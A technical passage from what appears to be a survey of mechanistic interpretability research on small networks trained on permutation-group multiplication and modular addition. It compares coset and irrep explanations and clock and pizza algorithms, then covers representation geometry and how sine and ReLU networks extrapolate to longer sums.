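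Each of these tables also lies entirely in one Fourier component. The entries of the second table average to zero, so it has no constant part. Each of its values occurs once with an even permutation and once with an odd one, so it has no sign part either. That leaves only the 2 × 2 irrep. On the triangle, b moves corner 3 to some corner, and the table gives how far along one edge that corner lies. The three corners give three values, which the ReLU turns into an on-off rule about the product. The Fourier description of the tables is exact, but it doesn't include the rule.

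### Evidence that fits both accounts

Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, except for the permutation's sign. Yet Chughtai and colleagues had recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the units' outputs almost perfectly. These findings are compatible because each entry of a permutation matrix shows whether the permutation is in a particular coset. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if the permutation sends j to i and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum of units that detect these cosets can therefore reproduce the matrices, even if the network never multiplies them.

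The scores can't distinguish the two accounts either. Suppose a network scores c by counting the objects that ab and c send to the same place. This count is the trace of a permutation matrix, which equals the standard irrep's trace plus 1, so counting shared cosets and multiplying matrices would give the same ranking of answers.

Stander and colleagues therefore changed the networks and compared the results with what cosets predict. Taking absolute values improved the networks, and they counted this as evidence against the matrix account, which gave no reason to expect an improvement. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53. These networks have no cosets to use, because 53 is prime and the size of a subgroup always divides the size of its group.

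| Change to the network | S₅ | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% correct | 99.55% correct |
| Swap the two input tables | 1% | 3.85% |
| Negate one input table | 0% | 0% |
| Negate both input tables | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLUs with absolute values | loss falls from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³ | loss falls from 0.071 to 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83% |

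Every intervention had the same kind of effect in both tasks. The interventions were meant to tell the accounts apart, but they would have given these results even without cosets, because the answer in both tasks comes mainly from the absolute-value half of each ReLU, as in the network of Yip and colleagues. Negating both tables leaves the absolute value unchanged, and replacing each ReLU with an absolute value doubles the useful signal.

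The stronger evidence for cosets comes from the weights. Stander and colleagues found that units for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. For units that used different but related subgroups, often with the same irrep, the correlation was about zero. A unit's irrep alone is therefore not enough to predict which answers it supports. Subgroups and irreps also can't match one to one, because S₅ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreps.

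### How the units fit together

Wu and colleagues asked which values the tables take and how different units combine, which neither account had specified. They found that an irrep's matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, as the triangle's symmetries shuffle its corners. Each table entry is the position of one of these vectors along a fixed direction. They proved that a table has this form exactly when it uses a single irrep and is constant on cosets, so each earlier team had found half of the condition.

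In S₃, their full circuit has nine units, one for each choice of i and j. Each unit compares the object that a sends to i with the place b sends j, using the values 1, 0 and −1 as before. When it fires, it subtracts its output from the score of every answer that sends j to i and adds half its output to the other scores.

For every input pair, the nine units output one 2, two 1s and six 0s. The inputs determine only which unit outputs which number. The correct answer always scores 2 because every unit that could lower its score has a preactivation of zero.

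| Candidate answer | Score from the nine units | Score from the matrix formula |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 2 |
| Off by one swap (three answers) | 0.5, 0.5 and −1 | 0 |
| Off by a rotation (two answers) | −1 | −1 |

The matrix formula explains 80 percent of the variance in these scores, although the circuit never multiplies two matrices. The formula also gives the right answer a larger lead, 2 instead of 1.5, so replacing the real scores with the formula's would reduce the loss, as it did for Chughtai and colleagues. For the corresponding circuit on five objects, with evenly spaced values like those in an example by Stander and colleagues, the formula explains only 53 percent. The poor fits in S₅ may therefore come from the mechanism itself rather than from imprecise multiplication.

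The size of the vector set also explains why some irreps appear more often than others, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Across 50 networks trained on S₅, the choice of irreps varied, but the standard irrep appeared far more often than another irrep with matrices of the same size. The standard irrep permutes a set of five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 units. The other irrep needs at least ten vectors and therefore 100 of the 128 available units. For S₅, irreps become rarer in order of the size of these sets rather than the size of their matrices.

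### What the proof covered

The circuit's regularity makes a compact proof possible. Every input produces the same outputs in a different arrangement, so running the idealised network once gives its margin for all 14,400 pairs.

The guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4 percent over 100 networks, but it was zero for about half of them and at least 95 percent for most of the others. Inspecting the weights helped explain the failures. In 45 networks, either the units for one irrep didn't share a single direction, or some of the required units were missing. The average guarantee was close to zero for these networks and 91.7 percent for the other 55.

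Wu and colleagues don't know exactly how the irregular networks work. The networks without a shared direction tended to have larger weights and a higher loss, which suggests that training reached a worse solution. Those with missing units may approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as Yip and colleagues' network approximates an integral. Irregular networks made up 48 percent of those trained on S₄ and 78 percent of those trained on A₅, the group of even permutations of five objects.

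The coset account gave no useful guarantee on its own because it leaves too many values unspecified. It requires a unit's two table entries to cancel when the product is in a certain coset, but doesn't fix their sum for other products. It also leaves the output weights mostly unconstrained and omits the output bias. Wu and colleagues don't treat this failure as strong evidence against the coset account. They report no separate proof for the matrix account, which leaves the ReLU step unexplained.

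### Later work

Researchers still describe the dispute differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which looks for approximate cosets in modular addition, treats the coset result as refuting the claim that all such networks multiply matrices. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) says only that Chughtai and colleagues "claimed" their algorithm extended to all groups. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still describes the networks as using algorithms based on irreps, and leaves open which irreps training selects. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) mentions both readings without choosing between them.

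The most substantial new result is a proof by He and colleagues that, from almost every random start, training makes each unit in a network with squaring activations converge to a single irrep. The network trains on the full table, and the proof uses an approximation that holds while the network's scores are small. The coefficient matrices take the simplest possible form, in which a table records the position of one moving point along one direction. The proof also gives a relation between the input and output coefficients that Wu and colleagues had measured in ReLU networks.

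This supports the Fourier part of the combined account but not the coset part. In S₃, a table has coset structure only if its moving point lies on one of the triangle's lines of symmetry, as a corner does. Any other point has six different images under the group, so its table can take six different values. The theorem doesn't require the point to lie on a line of symmetry. Either the ReLUs or the limited number of units might favour the corners. Measuring coset concentration in squaring networks of several widths would help distinguish between these explanations.

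## Modular addition across attention types and input formats

The two teams in the dispute over permutations had described parts of the same structure. A similar dispute about modular addition concerns transformers that differ only in their attention layers. It bears on the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks trained on the same task learn the same internal solution. If this is true, an explanation of one network should also apply to others trained on the same task.

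### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer ReLU transformers to add modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, which calculates each number's weight from the two numbers. In Model A, they set all the attention weights to the same constant, so the attention layer only adds the two embeddings (the lists of values that represent the numbers inside the network). Both models learned embeddings that place the 59 numbers on circles, one circle per frequency.

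Zhong and colleagues argued that the models then compute the sum in different ways. Model B uses a method they called the clock, which multiplies the coordinates of the two points to add their angles, as in the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues. Model A takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc. They called this method the pizza. Instead of products, it needs absolute values, which ReLUs compute easily.

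The clock and pizza algorithms give formulas for the scores that differ only in the pizza's extra factor, |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, which is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Zhong and colleagues showed how a few absolute values can produce the pizza scores, since |cos t| − |sin t| stays within about 0.17 of cos 2t. Yip and colleagues, who later explained this step with an integral, point out that the earlier evidence for it in trained networks came from running every input.

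Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. In the pizza algorithm, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the two responses are identical. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread among all pairs. It is zero if the score depends only on a − b.

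| | Ideal pizza | Model A | Model B | Ideal clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 1 | 0.99 | 0.33 | about 0 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 | undefined |

In an ideal clock, the formula gives an angle of ω(a − b) between the two gradients at one frequency, so their similarity averages out to about zero. Model B's similarity is a third of the way from that value to the pizza's. An ideal clock also gives the right answer the same score for every pair, which makes distance irrelevance zero divided by zero. Model B's distance irrelevance of 0.85 therefore describes variation that the clock formula doesn't predict.

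The evidence that Model A uses the pizza algorithm is stronger. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from its embeddings, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the scores, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula. Model A's accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts, while Model B's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula fitted their network's full scores better, but this doesn't contradict the one-circle result, because keeping only one circle removes the second wave, at double the frequency, that evens out the scores.

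Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with mixtures of learned and constant attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks' measurements changed fairly sharply from pizza-like to clock-like. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to switch, and at a width of 1,024 one network with fully learned attention still met the criteria for a pizza. So even in the original experiments, the type of attention alone didn't determine the algorithm.

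These comparisons cover a minority of the trained networks. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that formed clean circles, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the other networks for future study.

### Approximate cosets

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), proposes one description for all these networks. It starts from a "simple neuron", whose preactivation is one cosine of a plus one cosine of b, both at the same frequency:

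cos(ω(a − s)) + cos(ω(b − t)).

The unit's output weights form a cosine that peaks at the answer, s + t, which is Gromov's phase rule. The new claim is that this formula fits the first ReLU layer of every architecture, with or without attention.

The description also needs a substitute for cosets, because a prime modulus such as 59 has no useful ones. On a wave of frequency 15, adding 4 to a number moves it 60/59 of a turn, or just over a full turn. The numbers 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on are therefore neighbours on this wave, and their table entries are nearly equal. McCracken and colleagues call a run of these neighbours, such as −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, an approximate coset. If the frequency shares a factor with the modulus, some entries are exactly equal and exact cosets appear. At modulus 66 and frequency 11, numbers 6 apart have the same entry.

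The paper's theorem about ReLUs states that a simple neuron in the first layer fires on an approximate coset containing the right answer, and that units in later layers fire on combinations of approximate cosets. The result is weak because an approximate coset can be a run of any length. A cosine is positive on one unbroken run of neighbours, so every sinusoidal unit satisfies the theorem, as the paper's appendix acknowledges. At frequency 15, the run where a table is positive contains 29 of the 59 numbers.

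Knowing whether such a unit fires also gives almost no information about the sum. If the sum is fixed and a varies, the preactivation traces a single wave around zero, so about half of the pairs with that sum turn the unit on, whatever the sum is. In the small example with p = 5 and two cosine tables, the unit is on for two or three of the five pairs for each possible sum. The information is in how strongly the unit fires, since its average output is highest for sums near s + t and falls to zero for sums on the opposite side of the circle.

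Each S₃ unit in the previous section ruled out certain answers whenever it fired. A unit with cosine tables could do the same if it had a negative bias, which would keep it off for sums far from s + t. If the units have no negative bias, a table of which ones are on describes the computation poorly, and the smooth strength of their responses describes it better.

McCracken and colleagues compare the whole network to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by smaller numbers with no common factor. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the network, the units of one frequency give higher scores to answers near the right one on their wave, and adding up several frequencies leaves a single answer that scores high on all of them.

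Clocks and pizzas both fit this template, as would almost any solution that adds up a few waves. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features. Zhong and colleagues could accept the template and still maintain that their two models implement it differently.

The evidence for comparing the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem is also mixed. Networks trained with modulus 66 preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, which McCracken and colleagues count as evidence for the comparison. With modulus 91 (7 × 13), fully connected networks from 100,000 random starts showed no such preference. McCracken and colleagues count this in favour of their theory too, because it suggests that exact and approximate cosets work equally well. Since the theory fits both results, neither gives it much support.

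### How many frequencies are enough

The template makes a more definite prediction about the number of frequencies. Suppose a network uses m frequencies, drawn at random and equally strong, with clock-like scores. The right answer then scores m. McCracken and colleagues ask how large m must be so that, with probability ρ, every wrong answer scores at least δm less. Their answer for a modulus n is

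m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59 and ρ = 0.9, the numerator is 8.16 + 3.22 = 11.37.

| Required margin δ | Denominator | Bound on m | Frequencies needed | Right answer's score | Highest wrong score allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.45 | 4.65 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 13.57 | 14 | 14 | 7 |

The proof is heuristic. Among other shortcuts, it replaces 1 − cos x with x²/2, which is accurate only for small x and otherwise overstates the margin between the right answer and a wrong one. Estimating the probabilities directly from the cosines still gives failure rates within the allowed 10 percent in both cases, about 1 percent for 5 frequencies and about 7 percent for 14.

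The required number of frequencies depends on the modulus only through its logarithm, so a modulus a hundred times larger requires only about four more frequencies at δ = 0.1. In experiments with moduli up to 4,999 for fully connected networks and 4,013 for transformers, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically.

The formula gives a sufficient number of random frequencies, but trained networks can work with fewer. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 3, 15 and 17. With equal strengths and clock-like scores, the right answer would score 3 and the best wrong answer 1.94, a margin of 35 percent. The formula gives ten random frequencies for that margin. The frequencies in trained networks also aren't independent. McCracken and colleagues found that networks using frequency 2 were less likely to also use 1 or 4.

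Networks with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer don't follow the logarithmic rule. They learn about n/2 frequencies, which is all of them. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a few, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

### How well two cosines fit

McCracken and colleagues tested the simple-neuron formula by replacing units with their fitted waves. They trained ten networks for each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. A combination passed only if all ten networks kept 100 percent accuracy after the replacement. Most combinations passed, but the waves needed for deeper layers depended on the architecture.

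| Architecture | First ReLU layer | Later ReLU layers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one to four hidden layers | one cosine of a plus one of b | sums of such pairs, one per frequency |
| Transformers with constant or learned attention | one cosine of a plus one of b | also waves in a + b |

In narrow one-layer networks, many units carry a second frequency, as Yip and colleagues also found. This second frequency fades as the layer grows from 512 to 16,384 units, so the formula describes wide networks best. About a quarter of runs also contain what McCracken and colleagues call fine-tuning neurons, which combine several multiples of one frequency. In the network they examined, deleting a whole cluster of these neurons barely changed accuracy.

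The replacements support the formula over a wide range of training settings. But accuracy is a forgiving test, as Swaroop's replacements showed.

### A disc or a torus

If the formula holds, the phases of the units determine the geometry of the first layer. *On the geometry and topology of representations* proves this for a group of units that share a frequency. Write θ for ωa and η for ωb, and suppose that each unit has the same phase φ for both inputs. Then

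cos(θ + φ) + cos(η + φ) = (cos θ + cos η) cos φ − (sin θ + sin η) sin φ.

Only φ differs between units, so every unit in the group computes a weighted sum of the same two numbers, cos θ + cos η and sin θ + sin η. The group's preactivations therefore vary in only two dimensions, however many units it has. The two numbers are the coordinates of the vector sum of two points on a circle, and over all pairs of points these sums fill a disc.

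If the phases for a and b are unrelated, the units need four numbers: cos θ, sin θ, cos η and sin η. Two independent angles determine these numbers, so the shape is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the cosines together and the sines together flattens the torus into the disc. This loses information and causes the pizza's weak spot, because any two opposite points on the circle add up to zero, whatever a + b is.

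The paper then measured the shape with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The two transformers were Zhong and colleagues' own Models A and B.

| Network | Variance explained | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, embeddings added | over 99% by two components | disc |
| Transformer with constant attention (Model A) | over 99% by two components | disc |
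| Transformer with learned attention (Model B) | over 99% by two components | disc |
| Fully connected, embeddings concatenated | about 25% by each of four components | torus |

The geometry changed with the input format but not with the type of attention. Model B's result is the surprising one, because a clock would have produced a circle at this stage.

The percentages also show how closely the phases agree. If a unit's two phases differ by ε, the disc's two directions account for cos²(ε/2) of the unit's variance. A share above 99 percent means the typical difference is below about 12 degrees. For unrelated phases, the share averages one half, which gives four equal components. The four figures near 25 percent are too high for pure square waves, whose harmonics would lower each one to about 20 percent, but are consistent with the milder harmonics in Swaroop's tables, which would lower them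 only to about 24 percent.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* made a larger comparison, covering 703 networks in total according to its main text, or 703 of each architecture according to its appendix. For each unit, it recorded the pair (a, b) that activates the unit most. When the phases are equal, that pair lies on or near the diagonal a = b. The paper compared architectures using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. It also repeated Zhong and colleagues' measurements on every combination of inputs and answer instead of a sample of 100.

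| Comparison | Position of peaks | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| Constant attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.20 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Learned attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.10 |

The positions of the peaks are nearly the same for the two types of attention but differ for concatenated inputs. The paper concludes that the attention types are very close under all metrics, but its own appendix labels the value of 0.78 for gradient symmetricity a very strong difference. The two populations differ, although neither of Zhong and colleagues' measurements separates every pair of networks.

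The paper also studied deeper networks, using a method that counts the holes in a cloud of points. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and a hollow interior. The paper tested 100 networks for each architecture and depth. In the first layer, the points mostly formed discs for added embeddings and both kinds of attention, and tori for concatenated embeddings. Later layers moved towards a circle in every architecture. The method doesn't reliably detect small holes, so some of the apparent discs in later layers and scores may be circles or rings.

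### Why concatenation matters

When a fully connected network adds the embeddings, both numbers pass through the same weights, so each unit has the same lookup table for both. The architecture therefore produces the disc regardless of training. Constant attention constrains the phases slightly less strictly, because a transformer's residual path adds the second number's embedding once more, so the two phases can differ. Concatenation gives each number its own weights.

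But separate weights aren't enough to produce a torus. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed in 2023 that concatenating the embeddings gave "radically different results" from adding them. They then added embeddings from two separate tables. That network can represent any pair of lookup tables, as the concatenated one can, yet it behaved much like the network with one shared table.

Weight decay may explain this. In these networks, a unit's lookup table is the product of an embedding matrix and a weight matrix. Weight decay penalises the squares of the entries in both matrices, which has the same effect as penalising the sum of the product's singular values. This favours tables that vary in few directions. For ideal cosine tables of a fixed size, the penalty is 29 percent lower with equal phases than with unrelated ones when separate embeddings are added. When the embeddings are concatenated,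 the penalty is the same either way, so weight decay doesn't favour equal phases.

The same penalty grows with the square root of the number of frequencies, which might be why networks with a trainable embedding use fewer of them. That wouldn't explain why adding a second hidden layer also reduces the number. Training the two-table network without weight decay would be a simple test, since the phases should then be less likely to agree.

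### After the ReLU

The theorem about discs and tori assumes that each preactivation is a wave in a plus a wave in b, whereas a clock needs each preactivation to be a wave in a + b. The paper's remark that the clock can't occur under the theorem's hypotheses follows directly from this assumption, so the evidence against clocks has to come from measurements of trained networks.

Those measurements do not entirely rule out a clock. *On the geometry and topology of representations* reports in an appendix that some first-layer units in transformers with learned attention contain a wave in a + b, and it describes attention as a weak non-linearity. Such a wave can matter far more than its share of the variance suggests. For example, if a unit has two input cosines of height 1, an added wave in a + b of height 0.14 holds only 1 percent of the variance. Like the secondary waves in Yip and colleagues'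 network, this wave passes through the linear half of the ReLU, which halves its height to 0.07. The rest of the preactivation contributes to the right answer only through the ReLU's second harmonic, whose height averages 0.27.

So 1 percent of the variance can contribute about a quarter as much to the right answer's score as the other 99 percent. For pairs on opposite sides of the circle, that 1 percent can supply almost the whole score. Multiplication in the attention layer could therefore still contribute substantially even when two components explain over 99 percent of the variance. This could also help explain why gradient symmetricity still distinguishes the two types of attention.

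McCracken and colleagues' replacements partly answer this. When they replaced each first-layer unit with a pure cosine of a plus a pure cosine of b, the transformers with learned attention usually kept 100 percent accuracy, so those networks evidently don't need the waves in a + b to get the answers right. The loss would be more informative because it would show how much the waves add to the right answer's lead. If removing the waves from Model B raised its loss much more than removing the same share of variance from Model A, the two models would differ in how they use their discs.

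Clock-like scores also don't reliably show that a network implements a clock. A network with concatenated embeddings and unrelated phases can produce the clock formula without attention, as the construction from *Probability-Signature Dynamics* does. Such networks score at the clock end of the scale on Zhong and colleagues' measurements, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* concludes that these measurements actually detect whether the phases match.

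The paper also proposes a weaker form of universality, in which networks learn either one universal shape or a linear projection of it. Discs and tori satisfy this, but an explanation of a torus network doesn't fully apply to a disc network. Only the disc network is weak on opposite pairs, and an analyst who knew only that both shapes belong to one family would miss this difference.

### Later uses of the two names

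Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, state the result in a more defensible way. Both types of transformer contain pizza-like units in the first ReLU layer and clock-like waves in later layers and in the scores. On this reading, the clock and the pizza are stages of one computation. This reading leaves open how much each type of attention contributes to the second stage.

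*Assign and Add* (2026) provides some independent support, from a different task, for a picture in which attention mainly brings the numbers together. It studied a two-layer transformer that adds numbers given either directly or through variables. It reports that the addition takes place after the attention weights are set, in the matrices that move the attended information and in the ReLU-type layer that follows. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, a 2026 follow-up by McCracken and colleagues, also found the torus outside modular addition, in networks that add lists of remainders entry by entry, with units that fire only on cosets.

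Recent papers still use the two-algorithm view. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, credits Zhong and colleagues with showing that one task can have several solutions, and separately cites the work that unifies them. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (October 2026) still says that the standard transformer uses the clock algorithm. For Model B, the clock label describes the scores fairly well, but the input to the first ReLU layer is much closer to that of the pizza algorithm.

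## ReLU and sine networks on inputs of new lengths

An analyst can fit a formula to every possible pair of numbers, which leaves no new pairs to test it on, so testing it on new inputs requires longer sums. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* trains networks on short sums and tests them on much longer ones. It compares networks with sine activations to ReLU networks, which can only approximate sines.

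### Adding m numbers

The task is modular addition with m numbers instead of two. The input lists how often each number occurs. With modulus p = 5, the sum 2 + 2 + 4 becomes the counts 0, 0, 2, 0, 1, and the answer is 3. The networks have one hidden layer, so each hidden unit's preactivation is the sum of m entries from a single lookup table.

A sine network needs only two units to add m numbers modulo p. The first unit's table holds the angle 2πr/p for each number r, so its preactivation is the angle of the total, and raising the total by p leaves the sine unchanged. The second unit produces the cosine, which is the sine shifted by a quarter-turn. Its table adds π/(2m) to each entry, so the m numbers together contribute the quarter-turn. The output weights combine the two units into a score of cos(2π(total − c)/p) for each answer c, which is the clock formula.

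That shift works for only one length, but a bias of π/2 on the second unit works for every length. For odd p, the paper constructs a network without biases that has (p − 1)/2 units and fails only when the correct answer is 0, because all the sines are then zero and every answer gets the same score.

ReLU networks need more units as the sum gets longer. If we start with m zeros and change them to ones, one at a time, the correct answer goes up from 0 to p − 1 and then starts again at 0. Each unit's preactivation changes at a constant rate along this path, so each unit bends the scores at most once. But in every cycle the score for 0 has to rise above the score for 1 and then fall below it. Two straight lines cross at most once, so each cycle needs new bends. The paper uses a count of this kind to prove a lower bound on the width.

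A second theorem shows that a ReLU network without biases cannot exactly fit two input lengths that leave different remainders modulo p. Multiplying such a network's input by a positive number multiplies every score by the same number, so the highest-scoring answer stays the same. For example, the sums 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 have proportional counts, so the network must give them the same answer, although the correct answers are 2 and 3 (for p above 3).

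| Network | Units for one length m | Units for every length |
|---|---|---|
| Sine, with biases | 2 | 2 |
| Sine, no biases | 2 | (p − 1)/2, wrong only when the answer is 0 |
| ReLU, no biases | at least (m − p)/(p + 2) | impossible |

The ReLU results are less restrictive than they look. For p = 97 and m = 811, the longest sums in the experiments, the lower bound is only 8 units. The second theorem depends entirely on the networks having no biases.

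With biases, ReLU units can have kinks at any value of the total. Two weighted sums of their outputs can then trace a triangle as the total rises, returning to the start each time it increases by p. Each remainder has its own point on the triangle, and the output weights can give the highest score to the remainder whose point is nearest. Each lap takes three kinks, and the total of M numbers completes fewer than M laps. With one more unit for the total and one for a constant, 3M + 2 units give the right answer at every length up to M, or 59 units for M = 19.

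Beyond the last kink, however, the path leaves the triangle along a straight line. No finite ReLU network, with or without biases, can add correctly at every length, because as a sum of ones gets longer, the network's scores eventually become linear in the number of ones and the highest-scoring answer stops changing.

### Short sums in training, long sums in testing

The length experiments used networks with 1,024 units and no biases. The networks were trained on sums of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 13 or 19 numbers and tested on sums of up to 811 numbers. For p = 97, the training sets ranged from about 4,000 to 64,000 examples in total.

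Once the training set reached about 8,000 examples, the sine networks got perfect accuracy at the lengths they had trained on and nearly perfect accuracy at much longer ones. The ReLU networks performed poorly even at the training lengths, and on long sums their accuracy fell to chance, about 1 percent for p = 97. These results use the best weight decay for each accuracy figure, which makes both kinds of network look better. Adding biases made the sine networks reliable over a wider range of lengths and weight decays, but the paper doesn't report the same test for ReLU networks.

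The two theorems explain little of this collapse. The networks had far more than 8 units, and the scaling argument only rules out a network getting both proportional sums right, such as 3 + 8 and 3 + 3 + 8 + 8. A network could get the shorter sum right every time and fail only on the longer one. For p = 97, only about 0.03 percent of sums of four numbers are proportional to a shorter sum in this way, and the share is even smaller at the other lengths.

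A more likely cause is that the networks apply their waves at different stages. The sine network's tables are straight ramps, and it takes the sine of their total. In the ReLU networks of earlier sections, the tables themselves are waves, and the ReLU acts on their sum. Both arrangements can give the clock formula for two numbers. For m numbers, however, the ReLU arrangement needs the ReLU's m-th harmonic and an output phase m times the input phase. A unit with the right output phase for sums of two therefore contributes mostly noise to sums of four.

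The useful signal also shrinks quickly as the number of terms grows. With ideal cosine tables and matching phases, a ReLU unit's average contribution to the right answer is 0.135 for two terms, about 0.02 for four and about 0.00004 for fourteen. It is zero for any odd number of terms from three up, unless the table also contains a constant. This would explain the collapse if the trained ReLU networks use waves in this way, but the paper doesn't examine their tables.

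The paper's own ReLU construction, which resembles the pizza algorithm, has a similar weakness. The guarantee for this construction requires about 30 million units for three numbers and p = 97. The paper attributes this large width to the proof technique, since trained ReLU networks reach much larger margins at much smaller widths.

Sine networks also did better when training and test sums had the same length. With the same width and data, they were more accurate on new sums of two numbers (p = 307) and of four (p = 53). Their advantage grew as the networks became narrower, until training began to fail. A one-layer transformer adding three numbers modulo 97, trained on 4,000 to 24,000 examples, needed substantially less data with sine units than with ReLUs or GELUs.

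The theory gives one reason. For either activation, the number of examples that guarantees good accuracy grows roughly as the number of units times p, so a two-unit sine network that fits its training data needs only about p examples, up to logarithmic factors. A learner that treats all answers alike can't do much better, because it can't infer the label for a remainder missing from its training data. But the guarantee assumes that training finds a two-unit solution, and sine networks can be hard to train. With plain gradient descent on random batches, the paper's sine networks improved slowly and never matched the accuracy they reached with AdamW.

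### Past the last kink

A small example shows how a good imitation of a sine fails. Take a network with one input and five ReLU units:

f(x) = 0.827 · [ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − π/3) − ReLU(x − 2π/3) + ReLU(x − 4π/3) + ReLU(x − 5π/3)].

From 0 to 2π, its graph joins points on the sine curve with straight lines, and it never differs from sin x by more than 0.134. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard bound to ReLU networks. For pieces of width h, the error is at most h²/8 times the curve's largest second derivative, or 0.137 here. Halving the width of the pieces divides the bound by four, but no finite number of pieces removes the error. Trained networks usually have larger errors. In 23 of 24 runs in which Rocha and colleagues fitted networks to x², the error exceeded the bound for lines joining points on the curve.

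The best fit of a single wave to the network's outputs between 0 and 2π is 0.912 sin x, which explains 99.8 percent of the variance.

| Input | sin x | Network | Fitted wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 3π/2 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.91 |
| 5π/2 | 1 | 1.30 | 0.91 |
| 7π/2 | −1 | 3.90 | −0.91 |
| 4π | 0 | 5.20 | 0 |

Above 5π/3, all five units are on, so the network's output rises with a constant slope of 0.827, while the fitted wave keeps turning back towards zero.

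Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that the output of any ReLU network approaches a straight line in every direction away from the origin, while a tanh network's output approaches a constant. Neither can therefore continue a periodic function indefinitely. The theorem doesn't specify how far out the straight line begins, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that in trained ReLU networks it begins almost immediately outside the training data, where straight lines explained more than 99 percent of the variance. They also proved a version of this result for extremely wide networks with one hidden layer.

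Because a ReLU network's output is made of flat pieces, it can extrapolate correctly only if the training data contain every kink in the true function. A network trained on |x| over an interval containing the corner can continue it correctly, because the function is straight on both sides. But Rocha and colleagues point out that a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth can't continue the other 47, even though ReLUs could represent all fifty exactly.

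Outputs inside the training range may not show how a function continues outside it. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compare sin x with a polynomial of degree nine. The two differ by less than 0.007 between −π and π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. If the noise in the data is large enough relative to the difference inside the range, no test on those data can reliably tell the two functions apart. Someone explaining a trained network has more information, because the weights determine where its kinks are.

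Aguilar and colleagues also trained the same tanh architecture to fit sin x, using two kinds of input. The network that received x had an error of 0.3 percent inside the training range and 156 percent outside it. The network that received sin x and cos x had an error of 0.3 percent both inside and outside the range. The second network could extrapolate because its input was already periodic.

Sine activations can have the same benefit, but they make training harder. Shifting a sine unit's preactivation by 2π leaves its output unchanged, and Ziyin and colleagues argue that this creates many poor local solutions. They proposed the activation x + sin² x, which keeps rising while it oscillates. Their network, trained on sin x, continued the function beyond the training range at the right frequency but with a slightly wrong height.

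### From regions to waves

A ReLU network's linear pieces also determine its Fourier transform, which describes a function on a continuous input as a combination of waves of all frequencies. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) derives this transform for networks of any width and depth.

The case of one input is easy to work out. The slope of a piecewise-linear function is constant except at the kinks, so its second derivative is a set of spikes, one per kink. A spike contains every frequency equally. Undoing the two derivatives divides the wave of frequency k by k², so the Fourier transform is

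−(1/k²) Σⱼ cⱼ e^(−ikxⱼ),

where xⱼ is the position of a kink and cⱼ is the change in slope there. (The complex exponential records the phase of each wave.) The tent from the first section has kinks at 0, 1 and 2, with slope changes of 1, −2 and 1. Its wave of frequency k therefore has a strength of 2(1 − cos k)/k². These strengths fade as k rises, but the waves never stop.

With d inputs, the transform is a sum over the linear regions. Apart from a constant factor, region Rⱼ with slopes Aⱼ contributes

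(Aⱼ · k / |k|²) × (the Fourier transform of the region's shape),

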